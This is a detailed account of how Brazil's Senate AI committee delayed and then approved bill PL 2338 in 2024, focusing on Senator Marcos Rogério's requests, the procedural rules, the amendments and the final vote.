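# Marcos Rogério and the Delayed Senate Committee Vote on Brazil's AI Bill, PL 2338, in 2024

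## The AI bill, the committee and the rules for putting off a vote

Bill 2338 of 2023 (PL 2338) would set rules for developing and using artificial intelligence in Brazil. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Federal Senate, introduced it on 3 May 2023. Before it could reach the full Senate, it had to pass the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA in Portuguese). The committee first put the bill on its agenda for 12 June 2024, and senators expected a vote that month, but the committee did not vote until 5 December, 176 days after the first agenda date. The delay included a cancelled meeting, a pause for study, new hearings and several postponements, all dated in the Senate's procedural log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Marcos Rogério, an opposition senator from the Amazonian state of Rondônia, was one of several people who asked for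 more time.

### What PL 2338 proposed

The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people or society. Miguel Matos, who chaired Congress's advisory council on media and communication, described the bill this way at a floor debate on 11 June 2024, recorded in Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024). He also highlighted its transparency requirements, the responsibility it places on developers, its protection of personal data and basic rights, and its supervision system. At the same debate, Carlos Viana, the senator who chaired the CTIA, gave examples of the harm he had in mind. A system might discover that a loan applicant's relatives are in default and make the loan harder to get, or a person might struggle to buy health cover because of a parent's illness.

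Existing bodies would do most of the supervision. Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur (the senator who analyses a bill and its amendments and proposes the text for the vote), explained the design at the committee's fifteenth meeting on 24 April 2024, recorded verbatim in Senado Federal's *15ª* (2024). The central bank would oversee AI in finance, the health regulator AI in health, and the telecoms agency AI in telecoms. The executive branch would designate one authority to coordinate them in a national system. The government wanted the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) to take that role. Gomes did not think Brazil could afford to build a new agency, so he favoured the idea, provided that the government restructured and strengthened the ANPD.

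His April text also had a new chapter on generative AI, with duties against false news, hate and violence and a commitment to preserve "information integrity". In the bill this term covers the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information. Marcos Rogério later attacked it as an opening for state control of speech.

### From the jurists to the April text

Pacheco's bill grew out of a commission of jurists that the Senate presidency set up in 2022, chaired by the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had already sent the Senate another bill, PL 21 of 2020, and individual senators had filed others, so Pacheco asked for a temporary committee to consider them all together. The committee, known as the CTIA, was created on 15 August 2023 and given up to 120 days to do its work. The next day the Senate presidency sent it PL 2338 and five related bills,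 and on 23 August Gomes became rapporteur. Four more bills were added in February 2024.

The need for more consultation became a standard argument for waiting, so it matters how much had already taken place. Gomes told the April meeting that there had been more than 140 public hearings. The Senado Federal's log lists ten in the CTIA up to that point, all between 17 October and 1 November 2023, with just under 70 appearances by invited speakers. That fits Viana's figure of almost 70 specialists, so Gomes was presumably counting other kinds of meetings or meetings held elsewhere. Ten hearings in about two weeks is still a fair amount, and they covered health, crime, elections, the courts, industry and regulation abroad, but they all took place before anyone had seen the text that Gomes would propose.

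He published that text on 24 April 2024. He stressed that it was preliminary, since it was not a formal report under the Senate's rules and did not recommend how to vote. It merged PL 2338 with the Chamber's bill and eased the rules for some developers. The law would not cover systems still being researched in a controlled setting, or free and open software, unless they were high-risk. Smaller firms would have simpler rules. The text also added a chapter on public support for AI research and education, for which Gomes thanked the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), a business association, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups. According to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), anyone could send suggestions until 8 May. The formal report followed on 7 June.

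In his April speech, Gomes said that regulating AI was not urgent, "as some want to claim", but that protecting citizens' rights was. He also spoke of finishing the work by the end of the year, in time for Brazil's turn as host of the G20. A December vote roughly matched that timetable, so his remarks do not fit well with the idea that June was a natural deadline missed because of obstruction.

### The senators and their parties

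The abbreviation PL stands for both *projeto de lei* (bill) and *Partido Liberal* (Liberal Party). Marcos Rogério, Gomes and the committee's vice-chair, Marcos Pontes, all belonged to the Liberal Party. Gomes represented Tocantins and had recently served as government leader in Congress. Pontes, an astronaut and former science minister, represented São Paulo. Viana, the chair, belonged to Podemos and represented Minas Gerais. In April he was also preparing to run for mayor of Belo Horizonte.

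The dispute over timing was not simply between government and opposition. Gomes, who wrote the text, and Rogério, who wanted it delayed, belonged to the same party, and Gomes had worked closely with President Lula's ministers. He thanked several of them by name at the April meeting, which one of them, Alexandre Padilha, attended. Pontes's position was somewhere between theirs. In November 2023 he had filed a complete alternative text, the first amendment the committee received, and he told the April meeting that Brazil ran a greater risk by not using AI than by using it. But he also praised PL 2338's approach to risk and Gomes's decision to open the text to comment.

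Marcos Rogério's formal position is less clear. The log lists his two postponement requests from July 2024 under his own name, but it lists some requests from the floor stage in December under party leaderships, including that of the Liberal Party. He therefore signed the July requests as an individual senator, whatever leadership post he may have held at the time.

Marcos Rogério's membership of the CTIA is also uncertain, at least for the spring. The April minutes of the Senado Federal name 17 senators as present, counting Viana, and five as absent. He is on neither list, which suggests that he was not a full member then, though he could have been a substitute. He filed amendments in the committee from 18 June, but this is weak evidence that he was a member, because Carlos Portinho, Mecias de Jesus and Rogério Carvalho, who are also missing from the April lists, did the same. Any senator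 may attend a committee meeting and join the discussion, so he did not need a seat to argue there.

### How a report moves through the committee

The internal rules of the Senado Federal, cited here in their 2011 edition, set out the bill's path. The Senate has amended the rules since, but the provision most relevant to this episode seems to have kept its numbering. According to the log, Viana granted senators time to study the report in June 2024 under article 132, paragraphs 1 and 4, and the same paragraphs govern such a pause in the 2011 text.

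Under article 89, the chair directs the committee's work, appoints the rapporteur and rules on points of order, which are formal complaints that a procedure has broken the rules. He can call an extraordinary meeting on his own initiative, while other members need the committee's approval. Members should receive the agenda at least two working days before a meeting, except in urgent cases. The CTIA apparently did not always give that much notice, since the log entries that put the bill on the agenda for 18 June and 4 July are each dated the day before.

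Under article 108, a committee can meet only if a majority of its members are present. Article 109 adds requirements for what the Senate calls terminative decisions, in which a committee settles a bill itself and the full Senate normally never votes on it. For these decisions, members vote by roll call with a majority of them present, and a majority of the votes cast decides. PL 2338 was always going on to the full Senate, so in the 2011 wording article 108 applied to it. Either way, senators can prevent a meeting if enough of them stay away, but one senator cannot do it alone.

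After the rapporteur reads his report to the committee, a senator can ask for a review, which is time to study the file before the vote. Under Article 132, the senator must ask when the rapporteur's position becomes known, and the committee can accept such a request only once, for at most five days, with no extension. If several senators ask, their five days run at the same time, which is called a collective review. Fabiano Contarato and Weverton, not Marcos Rogério, requested the review in the CTIA on 18 June.

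The article has no provision for a rapporteur who comes back with a changed text, which happened repeatedly in the CTIA. Gomes's report recommended a substitute text, a full rewrite to replace the original bill, and he revised it through supplementary reports that dealt with newly filed amendments. It is unclear whether a revised text gives senators a new right to review. A strict reading would allow only one review, but a senator given new pages could fairly argue that the pause is meant to let people read what they are voting on. The review period was in dispute by July, when a point of order also came before the chair.

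Amendments are the slower way to gain time. Members of a committee may propose them to any bill. Other senators may propose them only to certain kinds of bill, including ordinary bills by a senator, and only within five working days of publication. The article sets no such deadline for members. Since the committee's opinion must reach a conclusion on every amendment, each new batch gives the rapporteur more work, and each supplementary report gives unhappy senators new text to amend. The numbering in the CTIA had reached 198 by 3 December. Not all of this was obstruction, since supporters of the bill also filed amendments and Gomes accepted many of the amendments in whole or in part.

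A senator can also propose hearings, but the committee has to approve them, and under article 93 it may vote to do without them. Once approved, hearings are easy to hold, because only two members need to be present, according to a more recent extract from the rules, Senado Federal (1970). A senator can also submit a written request to postpone discussion or voting, as Marcos Rogério did in July. Finally, any senator who wants a delay can raise a point of order, but the chair decides it.

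One senator can do little alone to delay a vote. The review comes closest to a personal right, and it accounts for at most five of the 176 days. Amendments make more work for the rapporteur, but article 122 doesn't require the chair to delay a vote until they stop coming. A delay of months needs the consent of someone with more power: a majority that votes for hearings or stays away, a rapporteur who wants to keep negotiating, or a chair who leaves the bill off the agenda. Viana's and Gomes's answers to Marcos Rogério therefore matter as much as his requests.

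The report needs a majority to pass, and the chair breaks a tie. If it passes, it becomes the committee's official opinion, and opponents can attach a dissenting text. If the rapporteur loses, the chair names a new one from the winning side, who normally presents the winning opinion at the next ordinary meeting, so a defeat also causes delay. The bill went straight from the CTIA to the full Senate, which approved it on 10 December, five days after the committee did.

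Two further rules limited how long the vote could be put off. If the only committee handling a bill misses its deadline, the full Senate can vote to take up the bill without the committee's opinion. Under Article 76, a temporary committee that has not finished by the end of the year's legislative session can ask to continue, but only until the end of the next session. The CTIA's original 120 days ran out in December 2023. Because the committee dated from August 2023, it could continue only until December 2024.

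## June and July 2024: new hearings, a disputed review period and an open-ended postponement

Senators expected to vote on PL 2338 on Wednesday 12 June. ANPR's *Resultado da Agenda Legislativa Semanal*, a weekly bulletin from the association of Brazil's federal prosecutors, announced the vote for the day after the floor debate. The committee cancelled the meeting at 9.55 that morning, about four hours before it was due to start. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA, em 12 de junho de 2024* (2024) records the cancellation but gives no reason.

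That agenda listed six amendments to the bill. By 13.01 on 18 June, two and a half hours before the committee finally met, there were 55, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA, em 18 de junho de 2024* (2024). Some came from senators who did not oppose the bill. Fabiano Contarato of the Workers' Party (PT), President Lula's party, had filed several. A 56th, which arrived too late for Gomes's report, came from Weverton of the centre-left PDT.

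### 18 June: the report and the request for hearings

Viana opened the meeting of 18 June by complaining about the delay. According to the verbatim record, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), he told senators that he and Gomes had been trying for three weeks to deliver the report, and that people kept raising points they could have raised long before. The committee's term ran out in August and the winter recess was close. He wanted a vote before the recess and said that repeated requests meant only to delay it would do the country a disservice.

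Marcos Rogério spoke next. He told Viana that he understood the concern about time and had filed a set of requests relating to it, though he did not say what they asked for. He argued that the subject was not an everyday matter in any parliament and that Europe, which had moved first, had already had to revise its rules. He said companies and associations from various sectors had been coming to his office with demands, and he considered them all legitimate. He wanted the technology to develop, with safeguards. He also praised Gomes for not being too attached to his own report, and said that talking with Gomes earlier that day had reassured him. He promised to study the subject in depth and contribute more when the committee debated the text.

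Viana objected that people who had taken part in the hearings had already produced 40 amendments, and asked what could justify another 40 or 50 on a subject the committee had been discussing for a year. Marcos Rogério replied that each senator was free to file his own. Viana answered that if the same sector was behind the new amendments, something was going on. He added that dialogue must not become a way to put the bill off until the second half of the year.

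Other senators went further than Marcos Rogério did that afternoon. Laércio Oliveira, of the right-wing PP, had filed almost 30 amendments and wanted the hearings held before Gomes read his report. Oliveira said he was about to become rapporteur of a bill that had been in Congress for 12 years, and that PL 2338 was a baby by comparison. Marcos Pontes made the most substantial case for new hearings. He had chaired most of the earlier ones, which dealt with Pacheco's original bill. Gomes's text was now so different that some of the people who had spoken at those hearings felt unsure about it. Pontes thought there was time to hear them again and still vote by 17 July.

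His argument was good, because all the 2023 hearings came before Gomes's text. Contarato disagreed and said the committee had debated the subject exhaustively, but he too expected a pause for study once Gomes had read the report. Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, also expected a pause and even suggested that Viana could extend it, although the rules don't allow that. Wagner still wanted the committee to vote before the recess.

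Gomes found it strange that people who had attended all the hearings were now pressing for extensions. He called late amendments natural in lawmaking when they came from people who had only just noticed the bill. He compared the process to a 400-metre hurdles race in which someone wanted to put all the hurdles in the last ten metres. He said that from then on every company and association that wanted a change would have to put its name to it, and that anyone who wanted no regulation at all should admit it.

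Yet Gomes had also asked Viana and several party leaders for more time, on condition that the committee moved forward a little in the meantime. He explained that parts of the report were still under negotiation and that, because of last-minute bargaining, he did not fully agree with the text he was about to read out. Under the arrangement, he would read the report that day, and hearings and new amendments would follow.

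After the reading, Contarato asked for a review and proposed that it be collective. Weverton joined him, joking that Gomes should accept more of his amendments. Viana granted the review and reminded members that the rules allowed only one. The committee then approved Pontes's request for five more hearings, and no one spoke against it. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 16ª Reunião da CTIA, em 18 de junho de 2024* (2024) lists the same three senators. Neither request came from Marcos Rogério, though the hearings suited his case for more time.

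### How many hearings there had been

Senators gave conflicting figures for how much consultation had already taken place. On 18 June, Viana cited nine hearings, and Contarato cited ten, with more than 80 guests. Gomes attributed 50 to the commission of jurists and 70 more to the Senate committee. In the same speech, he repeated his April figure of more than 140 and also cited more than 300 hearings and seminars. Only Contarato's count of ten matches the Senate's procedural log.

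On 9 July Gomes gave the committee's total first as 12 hearings and an international seminar, then as 14 hearings. He also counted 103 contributions from speakers, which seems to be the sum of 87 presentations in the committee and 16 at the floor debate. This is probably the most useful figure, because it counts people who spoke rather than meetings of uncertain status. Rogério Carvalho, a PT senator defending the bill at the same meeting, put the number of hearings at three. The larger totals made requests for more time look unreasonable, but the committee itself held far fewer hearings.

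### Three hearings and a revised text

The committee condensed Pontes's five hearings into three, on 1, 2 and 3 July. On 3 July, Viana said that this twelfth hearing would be the last and that every guest proposed for the original five had been able to speak. However, the committee held another hearing in September under the same request (Senado Federal, 2024). The guests on 3 July included Google's government-relations manager in Brazil, a director of the banking federation, the singer Marisa Monte and the head of a voice actors' association (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024).

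At least one objection from the hearings seems to have had an effect, which suggests they did more than delay the vote. On 2 July Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, criticised a ten-year duty on developers in article 32, asking which version of a system it would cover when some systems change daily (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). Two days later Gomes revised the article's time limit so that developers of general-purpose and generative AI would have to keep technical documents for five years. He did not say whose criticism had prompted the change.

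Gomes presented the revision on 4 July in a supplementary report covering amendments 56 to 129, at least eleven of them by Marcos Rogério. Viana insisted that it only completed the earlier report. Most of the 15 listed changes were corrections or small adjustments, but some were substantive. Systems that recommend or distribute online content on a large scale would now count as high-risk only where they could pose significant risks to the law's basic principles. The high-risk list also no longer included systems that assess how much debt a person can carry. Gomes had argued on 18 June that these should stay on the list because of their consequences for people, but he now presented their removal as bringing the wording into line with an amendment he had already partly accepted.

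Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the record of that day's meeting, shows that Gomes returned to the subject of stalling before reading the new report. He was willing to take more time if the bill needed it, but he would not accept someone negotiating a point, winning it and then immediately looking for another buyer. He said the committee had to move forward on whatever it had already agreed, "because otherwise it isn't negotiation" but stalling and boycott. He also denied that the bill was a way of passing the separate legislation on fake news. Marcos Rogério did not speak at this meeting, and Gomes did not name him.

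Viana opened the meeting by promising a vote on the following Tuesday, 9 July. He closed it by announcing that, as agreed with all the members, "the collective review is granted", and called the next meeting for discussion and a vote. Nobody objected at the time, although according to the agenda he had read out less than an hour earlier, he had already granted a collective review on 18 June.

### 9 July: the point of order

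Marcos Rogério objected on 9 July. He interrupted with a point of order as Viana was asking the committee to approve the minutes of 4 July, and Viana made him register his attendance before hearing it (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024).

He accepted what he took to be Viana's reading of the rules, that a substantial change to a report could justify a second review. But he argued that a review is part of how a committee reaches a decision, and that a committee can decide only with a majority of its members present. The attendance list had shown six members when Viana granted the review on 4 July. He therefore concluded that there was no quorum, that the review was void, and that the committee should wait for a meeting with enough members before granting one properly.

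Viana rejected this at once. He said the collective review dated from the 18th meeting, not the 20th, where he had only made a comment. Marcos Rogério asked whether Viana had given senators a review of the new report. Viana said he had not, and had only allowed more time by not voting that day. Marcos Rogério replied that, in that case, his request had been granted in reverse. He then had it noted that the minutes contained no request for a review on 4 July.

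Viana's answer was partly right. There had been an earlier review, but it dated from the 16th meeting, on 18 June, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 21ª Reunião da CTIA, em 9 de julho de 2024* (2024). The 18th meeting was the hearing of 2 July. Viana had probably confused the date with the meeting number, because a few minutes later he also placed Pontes's request for hearings, which was also made on 18 June, at the 18th meeting.

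Viana's claim to have made only a comment is much weaker. On 4 July he had used the standard words for granting a review, and said that all the members had agreed to it. The agenda for 9 July gives him some support, because it mentions the reading of the supplementary report on 4 July but no second review. That omission doesn't prove that he never announced one. Marcos Rogério had described the events of 4 July correctly. Viana did not dispute Marcos Rogério's count of six members either, and so never ruled on whether a review needs a quorum.

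The point of order could not have delayed the vote for long on its own, and its argument did not require waiting until after October. Five days from 4 July ended on 9 July, the day set for the vote. If the committee had granted a new five-day review on 9 July, it would have ended on Sunday 14 July, leaving three working days before the recess began on the 18th. Pacheco, who wanted a vote before the recess, could still have had one, though the schedule would have been tight. If the committee had not reached a quorum until the following week, the five days would have run into the recess and the vote would have moved to August.

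### Viana's decision not to vote

After the minutes were approved, Viana announced that there would be no vote that day. He said that this was his own decision as chair, that he had already told Gomes, and that the committee would not vote until it had clarified every disputed point. The two had gone through the disputes that morning. The point of order therefore cannot have caused the postponement, since Viana had made his decision before it was raised and had just rejected it.

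He also said that there had never been any hurry to vote. That is hard to reconcile with his promise on 18 June to be firm about deadlines, or with his decision on 4 July to set a day and hour for the vote. More convincingly, he argued that a very controversial bill would not advance on the Senate floor or in the Chamber of Deputies.

Gomes agreed. He said that if the committee approved the text while it was under attack, it would sit untouched over the recess and might then be shelved in the Chamber, where other Senate bills were already waiting. He thanked the senators who had contributed to the postponement, naming Marcos Rogério and Izalci Lucas, another Liberal Party senator. His thanks are the best evidence that Marcos Rogério influenced the outcome. Marcos Rogério had spoken to Viana the week before and at length to Gomes, and those conversations probably had more effect than his failed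 point of order. But Gomes did not say what difference they had made, and Viana continued to call the decision his own.

The open-ended wait was longer than Marcos Rogério or Izalci had requested in the meeting, where Izalci had asked the committee to let the recess pass. Viana told reporters he thought a vote before the October municipal elections was very unlikely because senators would be busy in their home regions, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). He did not cite his own plan to run for mayor as a reason. Gomes thought the committee might still reach an agreement and vote sooner. Pontes had warned on 9 July that the discussion could not go on for ever, but he later told Congresso em Foco that the wait was healthy.

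### What the senators wanted from the extra time

In his announcement, Viana attacked people who were spreading claims of censorship. He said that some of them were making money from misinformation on social media, and that the Senate was no place for that kind of *picadeiro* (circus ring). Marcos Rogério thanked him for the postponement but said the word was inappropriate, especially for people who were examining the bill responsibly. Viana did not withdraw it. He distinguished what is popular, which interests everyone, from what is populist, which exploits fear and ignorance, and said that many of the bill's critics were populists. He did not accuse Marcos Rogério by name.

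Marcos Rogério said he had gone through the text article by article and found that only a small part of it was really about AI. He said the rest dealt with online networks in general and with disinformation, and that senators needed to understand how such rules would work in practice. As a former journalist, he found their possible effect striking. He said Brazil should follow free and democratic countries, and that the bill should move forward "at the right time, with the right text".

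The report of 18 June included a ban on AI systems designed to violate information integrity, and it discussed how recommendation systems can skew political debate. Viana's repeated claim that the bill had nothing to do with fake news or free speech was therefore too sweeping. Regulating such systems differs from regulating what people may say, but Marcos Rogério had a real provision to worry about. Pontes, who supported regulating AI, also thought that rules on fake news belonged in a separate law.

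Marcos Rogério was much less specific about the solution. He said that everyone wanted a law and that the choice was between a restrictive one and a more open one aimed at people who use AI to do harm. He claimed to have all his points ready but did not want to go into them that day. He proposed that senators discuss them one by one among themselves before the text came back to the committee. He also hoped that other committees would examine the bill, which would have added stages, though Viana had told senators on 18 June that no other committee would.

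Izalci asked for time for a different reason. Leaving fake news aside, he said he was concerned that the bill would drive young technology companies to work from other countries, and he had brought a CNI report to support this. He had also just filed new amendments. The twelve amendments the committee had received since 4 July were added to the agenda at 10.41, less than half an hour before the meeting began. When Viana said that every sector had been heard, Izalci answered that they had not been given what they asked for, and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had spent five years on the subject. Viana expected any law to need revising within two years, and Izalci replied that this one would need it the following week.

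Rogério Carvalho drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He said that no law could keep up with everything AI would bring, and that people improve a law only once they start using it. He wanted Brazil to make the necessary adjustments, settle the matter and avoid falling behind again. He also defended integrity, the idea that troubled Marcos Rogério, arguing that without it AI would distort everything built on the technology, including scientific work. Carvalho considered integrity the most important idea in the bill, which suggests that a few more weeks of drafting were unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

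Viana ended the meeting just after noon by promising that the committee would not give up on passing a law. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 21ª Reunião da CTIA, em 9 de julho de 2024* (2024) lists the bill as postponed, with no new date.

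## August to December 2024: the last delays and the committee's approval

After the July postponement, the committee did not return to the bill for 142 days. Marcos Rogério had the delay he wanted, and his two written requests to postpone the discussion and the vote remained undecided.

### One hearing in four and a half months

The committee met once in this period, on 4 September, for a hearing that Pontes had requested in June. It needed an extension to do so because its term was due to end in August. Gomes later counted five extensions in all, according to Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the verbatim record of the November meeting. He said that he, Viana and Pacheco had been responding to people in every sector who wanted more time, and he did not attribute any extension to Marcos Rogério. The extensions only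 allowed the committee to keep working, so it could still have voted at any point.

Viana was away for nearly all of this time. When he returned in November, he spoke of almost five months of leave and absence, and the minutes of the hearing, Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), record an authorised absence. Pontes was standing in as chair, so Viana's absence does not fully explain the wait.

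The hearing dealt with self-regulation and good practice. Pontes opened it by arguing that a law about a fast-changing tool should leave copyright, crime and fake news to other legislation. Marcos Rogério would make the same point about copyright in December. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association in Washington, wanted the committee to delete the two articles on individual rights and rely on duties for developers of high-risk systems. She said that companies might have to collect more personal data to honour some of those rights. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer, thought the bill was stricter in places than the European Union's law because it had copied the duties without the exceptions. He also defended the long wait, saying that each new version of the text had been more mature than the last. The other guests came from the CNI, a Rio de Janeiro technology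 institute and a Washington policy centre.

The minutes do not list Marcos Rogério among the members or visiting senators present. This is weak evidence of how much work he was doing, because in July he had proposed that senators settle the disputed points among themselves, and no minutes are kept of such talks. The amendments are better evidence of how senators used the time. According to the Senado Federal's log, they filed only eight between the July postponement and the November meeting, and none came from him.

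### 28 November: a new text and no second review

Marcos Rogério did not speak on 28 November either. The meeting lasted 39 minutes, and only Viana, Gomes and Rogério Carvalho joined the discussion. Gomes mentioned that many members were still at a meeting of party leaders. Before Gomes read his new supplementary report, Viana declared Marcos Rogério's July requests moot, so the committee never voted on either of them.

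The new text placed fewer obligations on developers. It no longer applied to people using AI for private, non-commercial purposes, or to research and testing before a system reached the market, apart from tests in real conditions. It also made developers' preliminary assessment of a system's risk good practice instead of a duty. Gomes partly credited this to an amendment that Senator Mara Gabrilli had filed on 4 November, so the delay produced at least one substantial change. He also stopped treating large scale as a sign of high risk, accepting Izalci's argument that most AI systems learn from large amounts of data.

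Information integrity stayed in the text. Gomes said it could not be separated from the need for free expression "with responsibility". He called the law's timing a dilemma because regulating too early could stifle innovation and regulating too late could allow irreparable harm. He was also kinder to latecomers than he had been in the winter, saying the affected sectors had been slow to pay attention but had enriched the text once they did.

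Viana then told members that they could not ask for another review, because this was only a supplement to an existing report. That settled in practice the question Marcos Rogério had raised in July, but it is hard to reconcile with Viana's announcement on 4 July, when he granted a collective review after the reading of a supplement of the same kind. By agreement with Gomes, senators could still file amendments until Monday 2 December, as Senado Federal's *Resultado da 23ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) notes. The vote would follow the next day.

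### 3 December: another 48 hours

Senators filed 47 amendments on that Monday, compared with eight in the previous four and a half months. Mecias de Jesus filed 19 of the 47 and Marcos Rogério filed six. Another arrived on Tuesday, after the deadline. Some of the amendments were probably tactical, but the deadline also forced senators from both government and opposition to put their objections in writing.

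Gomes answered with another supplementary report. The committee's staff added it to the agenda at 12.40 on Tuesday, seven minutes before the meeting's listed start, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). By 16.02 the same document marked the meeting as postponed.

According to Congresso em Foco, members of both the government and the opposition had questioned two points in the report. Viana said that Gomes had agreed to give the two sides 48 hours to respond, and that the committee would vote on Thursday. There would be no more amendments or reviews, and the vote would go ahead with or without a consensus. Pacheco had already put the bill on the full Senate's agenda for the same day. Unlike July's delay, this one was short and had an end date, and both camps contributed to it.

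Congresso em Foco did not name the two points. One was almost certainly information integrity and the related rules for online platforms, because senators from both sides returned to them on Thursday. The other may have been copyright, which Marcos Rogério described that day as his remaining disagreement, or a clause protecting free expression, which he had proposed in amendment 157. Gomes left that amendment out on 3 December and accepted it in full on 5 December, which is the only difference between the two days' lists of accepted amendments. The lists do not show every change of wording, but on this evidence the opposition gained something from the 48 hours.

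### 5 December: what changed in the text

The committee met at 10.12 on Thursday, and Marcos Rogério attended as a member. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), list him among the committee's members and the visiting senators separately. Whatever his status in the spring, he had a seat by December, though perhaps only as a substitute.

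Gomes began with the changes to his report, which the verbatim record gives in full (Senado Federal, *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). The most disputed changes came from two of Marcos Rogério's amendments.

Gomes partly accepted Amendment 153, removing from the high-risk list AI systems used in internet applications, for instance to recommend content. He had narrowed this entry in July, but now said it was too generic and could have unwanted effects on important sectors and on free expression. Mecias de Jesus and Izalci had also proposed removing it.

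The amendment also changed how the list could grow. Article 15 let the authorities supervising AI identify new kinds of high-risk system, and Gomes deleted one of their criteria, which was risk to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. He also deleted article 31, which linked generative AI to information integrity.

Amendment 157 added a new article 77 to prevent readings of the law that would restrict free expression. Gomes rejected a related amendment, number 154, because the words it targeted concerned the reporting of serious incidents.

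Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, immediately said his side wanted to reopen amendments 153 and 157 in the full Senate. He did not try to delay the committee over them, and he and Rogério Carvalho each filed a request for the full Senate to treat the bill as urgent.

### Marcos Rogério's speech

Marcos Rogério began by thanking Viana for being firm about moving the bill forward but "not inflexible" about members' concerns. He said a committee has to respect the time each person needs to understand a subject and to give way. He praised Gomes for listening to both extremes and for keeping the sharper arguments out of the public meetings. This is his clearest account of how he had worked since July, and it fits how rarely the records in between show him speaking.

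He said that regulation was necessary and that Brazil was late, but that regulating must not mean restricting or suffocating. In his view, the text before the committee was balanced "to a good extent", though not completely. He expected the full Senate to change parts of it, perhaps including some of the points he had won.

His main objection was to the bill's definition of information integrity. He asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable or accurate, and he thought such vague wording left room for every kind of control. He claimed that the executive had already created a sort of "ministry of truth", a government body with the power to judge what counted as disinformation, and he had wanted to keep the bill from reinforcing it. He said he was glad that the wording had been removed.

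Humberto Costa, a PT senator, had given the opposite view a few minutes earlier. He saw the issue as what AI companies sell, rather than who spreads false claims. He argued that someone who asks a system for an article, and perhaps pays for it, should get accurate information, and he thought opponents were creating an artificial disagreement.

Both had a point, but about different provisions. Marcos Rogério's worry was strongest for article 15, where a regulator would have used an open-ended term to decide which systems should carry heavier duties. Even there, a high-risk label would have put obligations on a system's makers and users, which is very different from having an official rule on what people may say. Costa's case fits a duty on developers much better, and he may have had something closer to article 31 in mind. Marcos Rogério also overstated his success. Randolfe praised the report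 that same morning for including information integrity as a principle, which suggests the idea survived even though the authorities could no longer use it to extend the high-risk list.

On copyright, Marcos Rogério said he agreed with the substance, because people's rights were being violated and the law had to respond. But he wanted the response in Brazil's copyright law, not in a law on AI. He argued that if both laws covered the same matter, courts would have to choose between the rule that a newer law prevails over an older one and the rule that a specialised law prevails over a general one. Artists might then get weaker protection than they expected. He suggested a separate copyright bill, handled urgently, so that Congress could pass the two bills together.

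The legal concern is reasonable, though drafters can often address it by stating how two laws fit together. But the separate bill Marcos Rogério was proposing did not yet exist, while the committee was about to approve the AI bill, so artists had reason to prefer the AI bill. Randolfe read out the names of dozens of artists who supported it, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres. Marcos Rogério did not press the point to a vote. He said he had dropped his own amendment on the subject out of respect for Gomes's position and would return to it in the full Senate.

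### The vote

Viana announced that the vote would be symbolic because there was consensus. In a symbolic vote, the report passes if nobody objects when the chair puts it to a vote. Nobody counts or records individual votes, so there is none on record for Marcos Rogério. Judging by his speech, he was almost certainly content for the report to pass.

Just before the vote, Viana read a statement on behalf of all the senators who had taken part. He said that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity. It was a strange thing to say on the committee's behalf, since Marcos Rogério had just spent several minutes attacking the term and Gomes had just deleted some of its main uses from the text. Marcos Rogério did not reply. The committee approved the report and both requests for urgency, and Viana closed the meeting at 11.30.

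Marcos Rogério, whom Brasil de Fato identified as leader of the opposition, said afterwards that the text had improved in his view and that he was happy with Gomes's work. André Fernandes, a member of the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, said the changes on information integrity weakened the bill.

### What happened to Marcos Rogério's amendments

Marcos Rogério filed 17 amendments in the committee, eleven in June and July and six on 2 December. The table shows their status in three versions of Gomes's report.

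| Amendments | 4 July | 28 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 74 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 78 | Rejected | Accepted in part | Accepted in part |
| 76, 79, 120 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted in part |
| 73, 77, 121, 122, 123 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 157 | Not yet filed | Not yet filed | Accepted |
| 151, 153, 158 | Not yet filed | Not yet filed | Accepted in part |
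| 152, 154 | Not yet filed | Not yet filed | Rejected |

In July, one of Marcos Rogério's eleven amendments had succeeded. By the end, Gomes had accepted three of his 17 amendments in full and seven in part. On 5 December Gomes attributed one of those seven, number 76, to Pontes, but the Senado Federal's log records that Marcos Rogério filed amendments 73 to 79. This was probably a careless error in Gomes's list, which also gave Pontes number 97, an amendment the log assigns to Laércio Oliveira.

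The change was smaller than the totals suggest. Gomes described the partial acceptance of amendments 76, 79 and 120 as a correction, saying he had already taken them up but had not mentioned it in earlier reports. Amendment 79 concerned the scope of the law and the rights of people affected by high-risk systems, while 76 and 120 concerned what Gomes called excessive requirements for impact assessments. So the text did not necessarily change that week when the three were reclassified from rejected to partially accepted.

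Other senators had asked for many of the same changes. Amendment 74 removed the requirement for companies to appoint a person in charge of AI governance, and Gomes accepted it together with one amendment from Pontes and two from Laércio Oliveira. He accepted part of Amendment 151 along with parts of six others on copyright. Amendment 158 and one from Nelsinho Trad both contributed to a new clause requiring periodic studies of whether the law needed updating.

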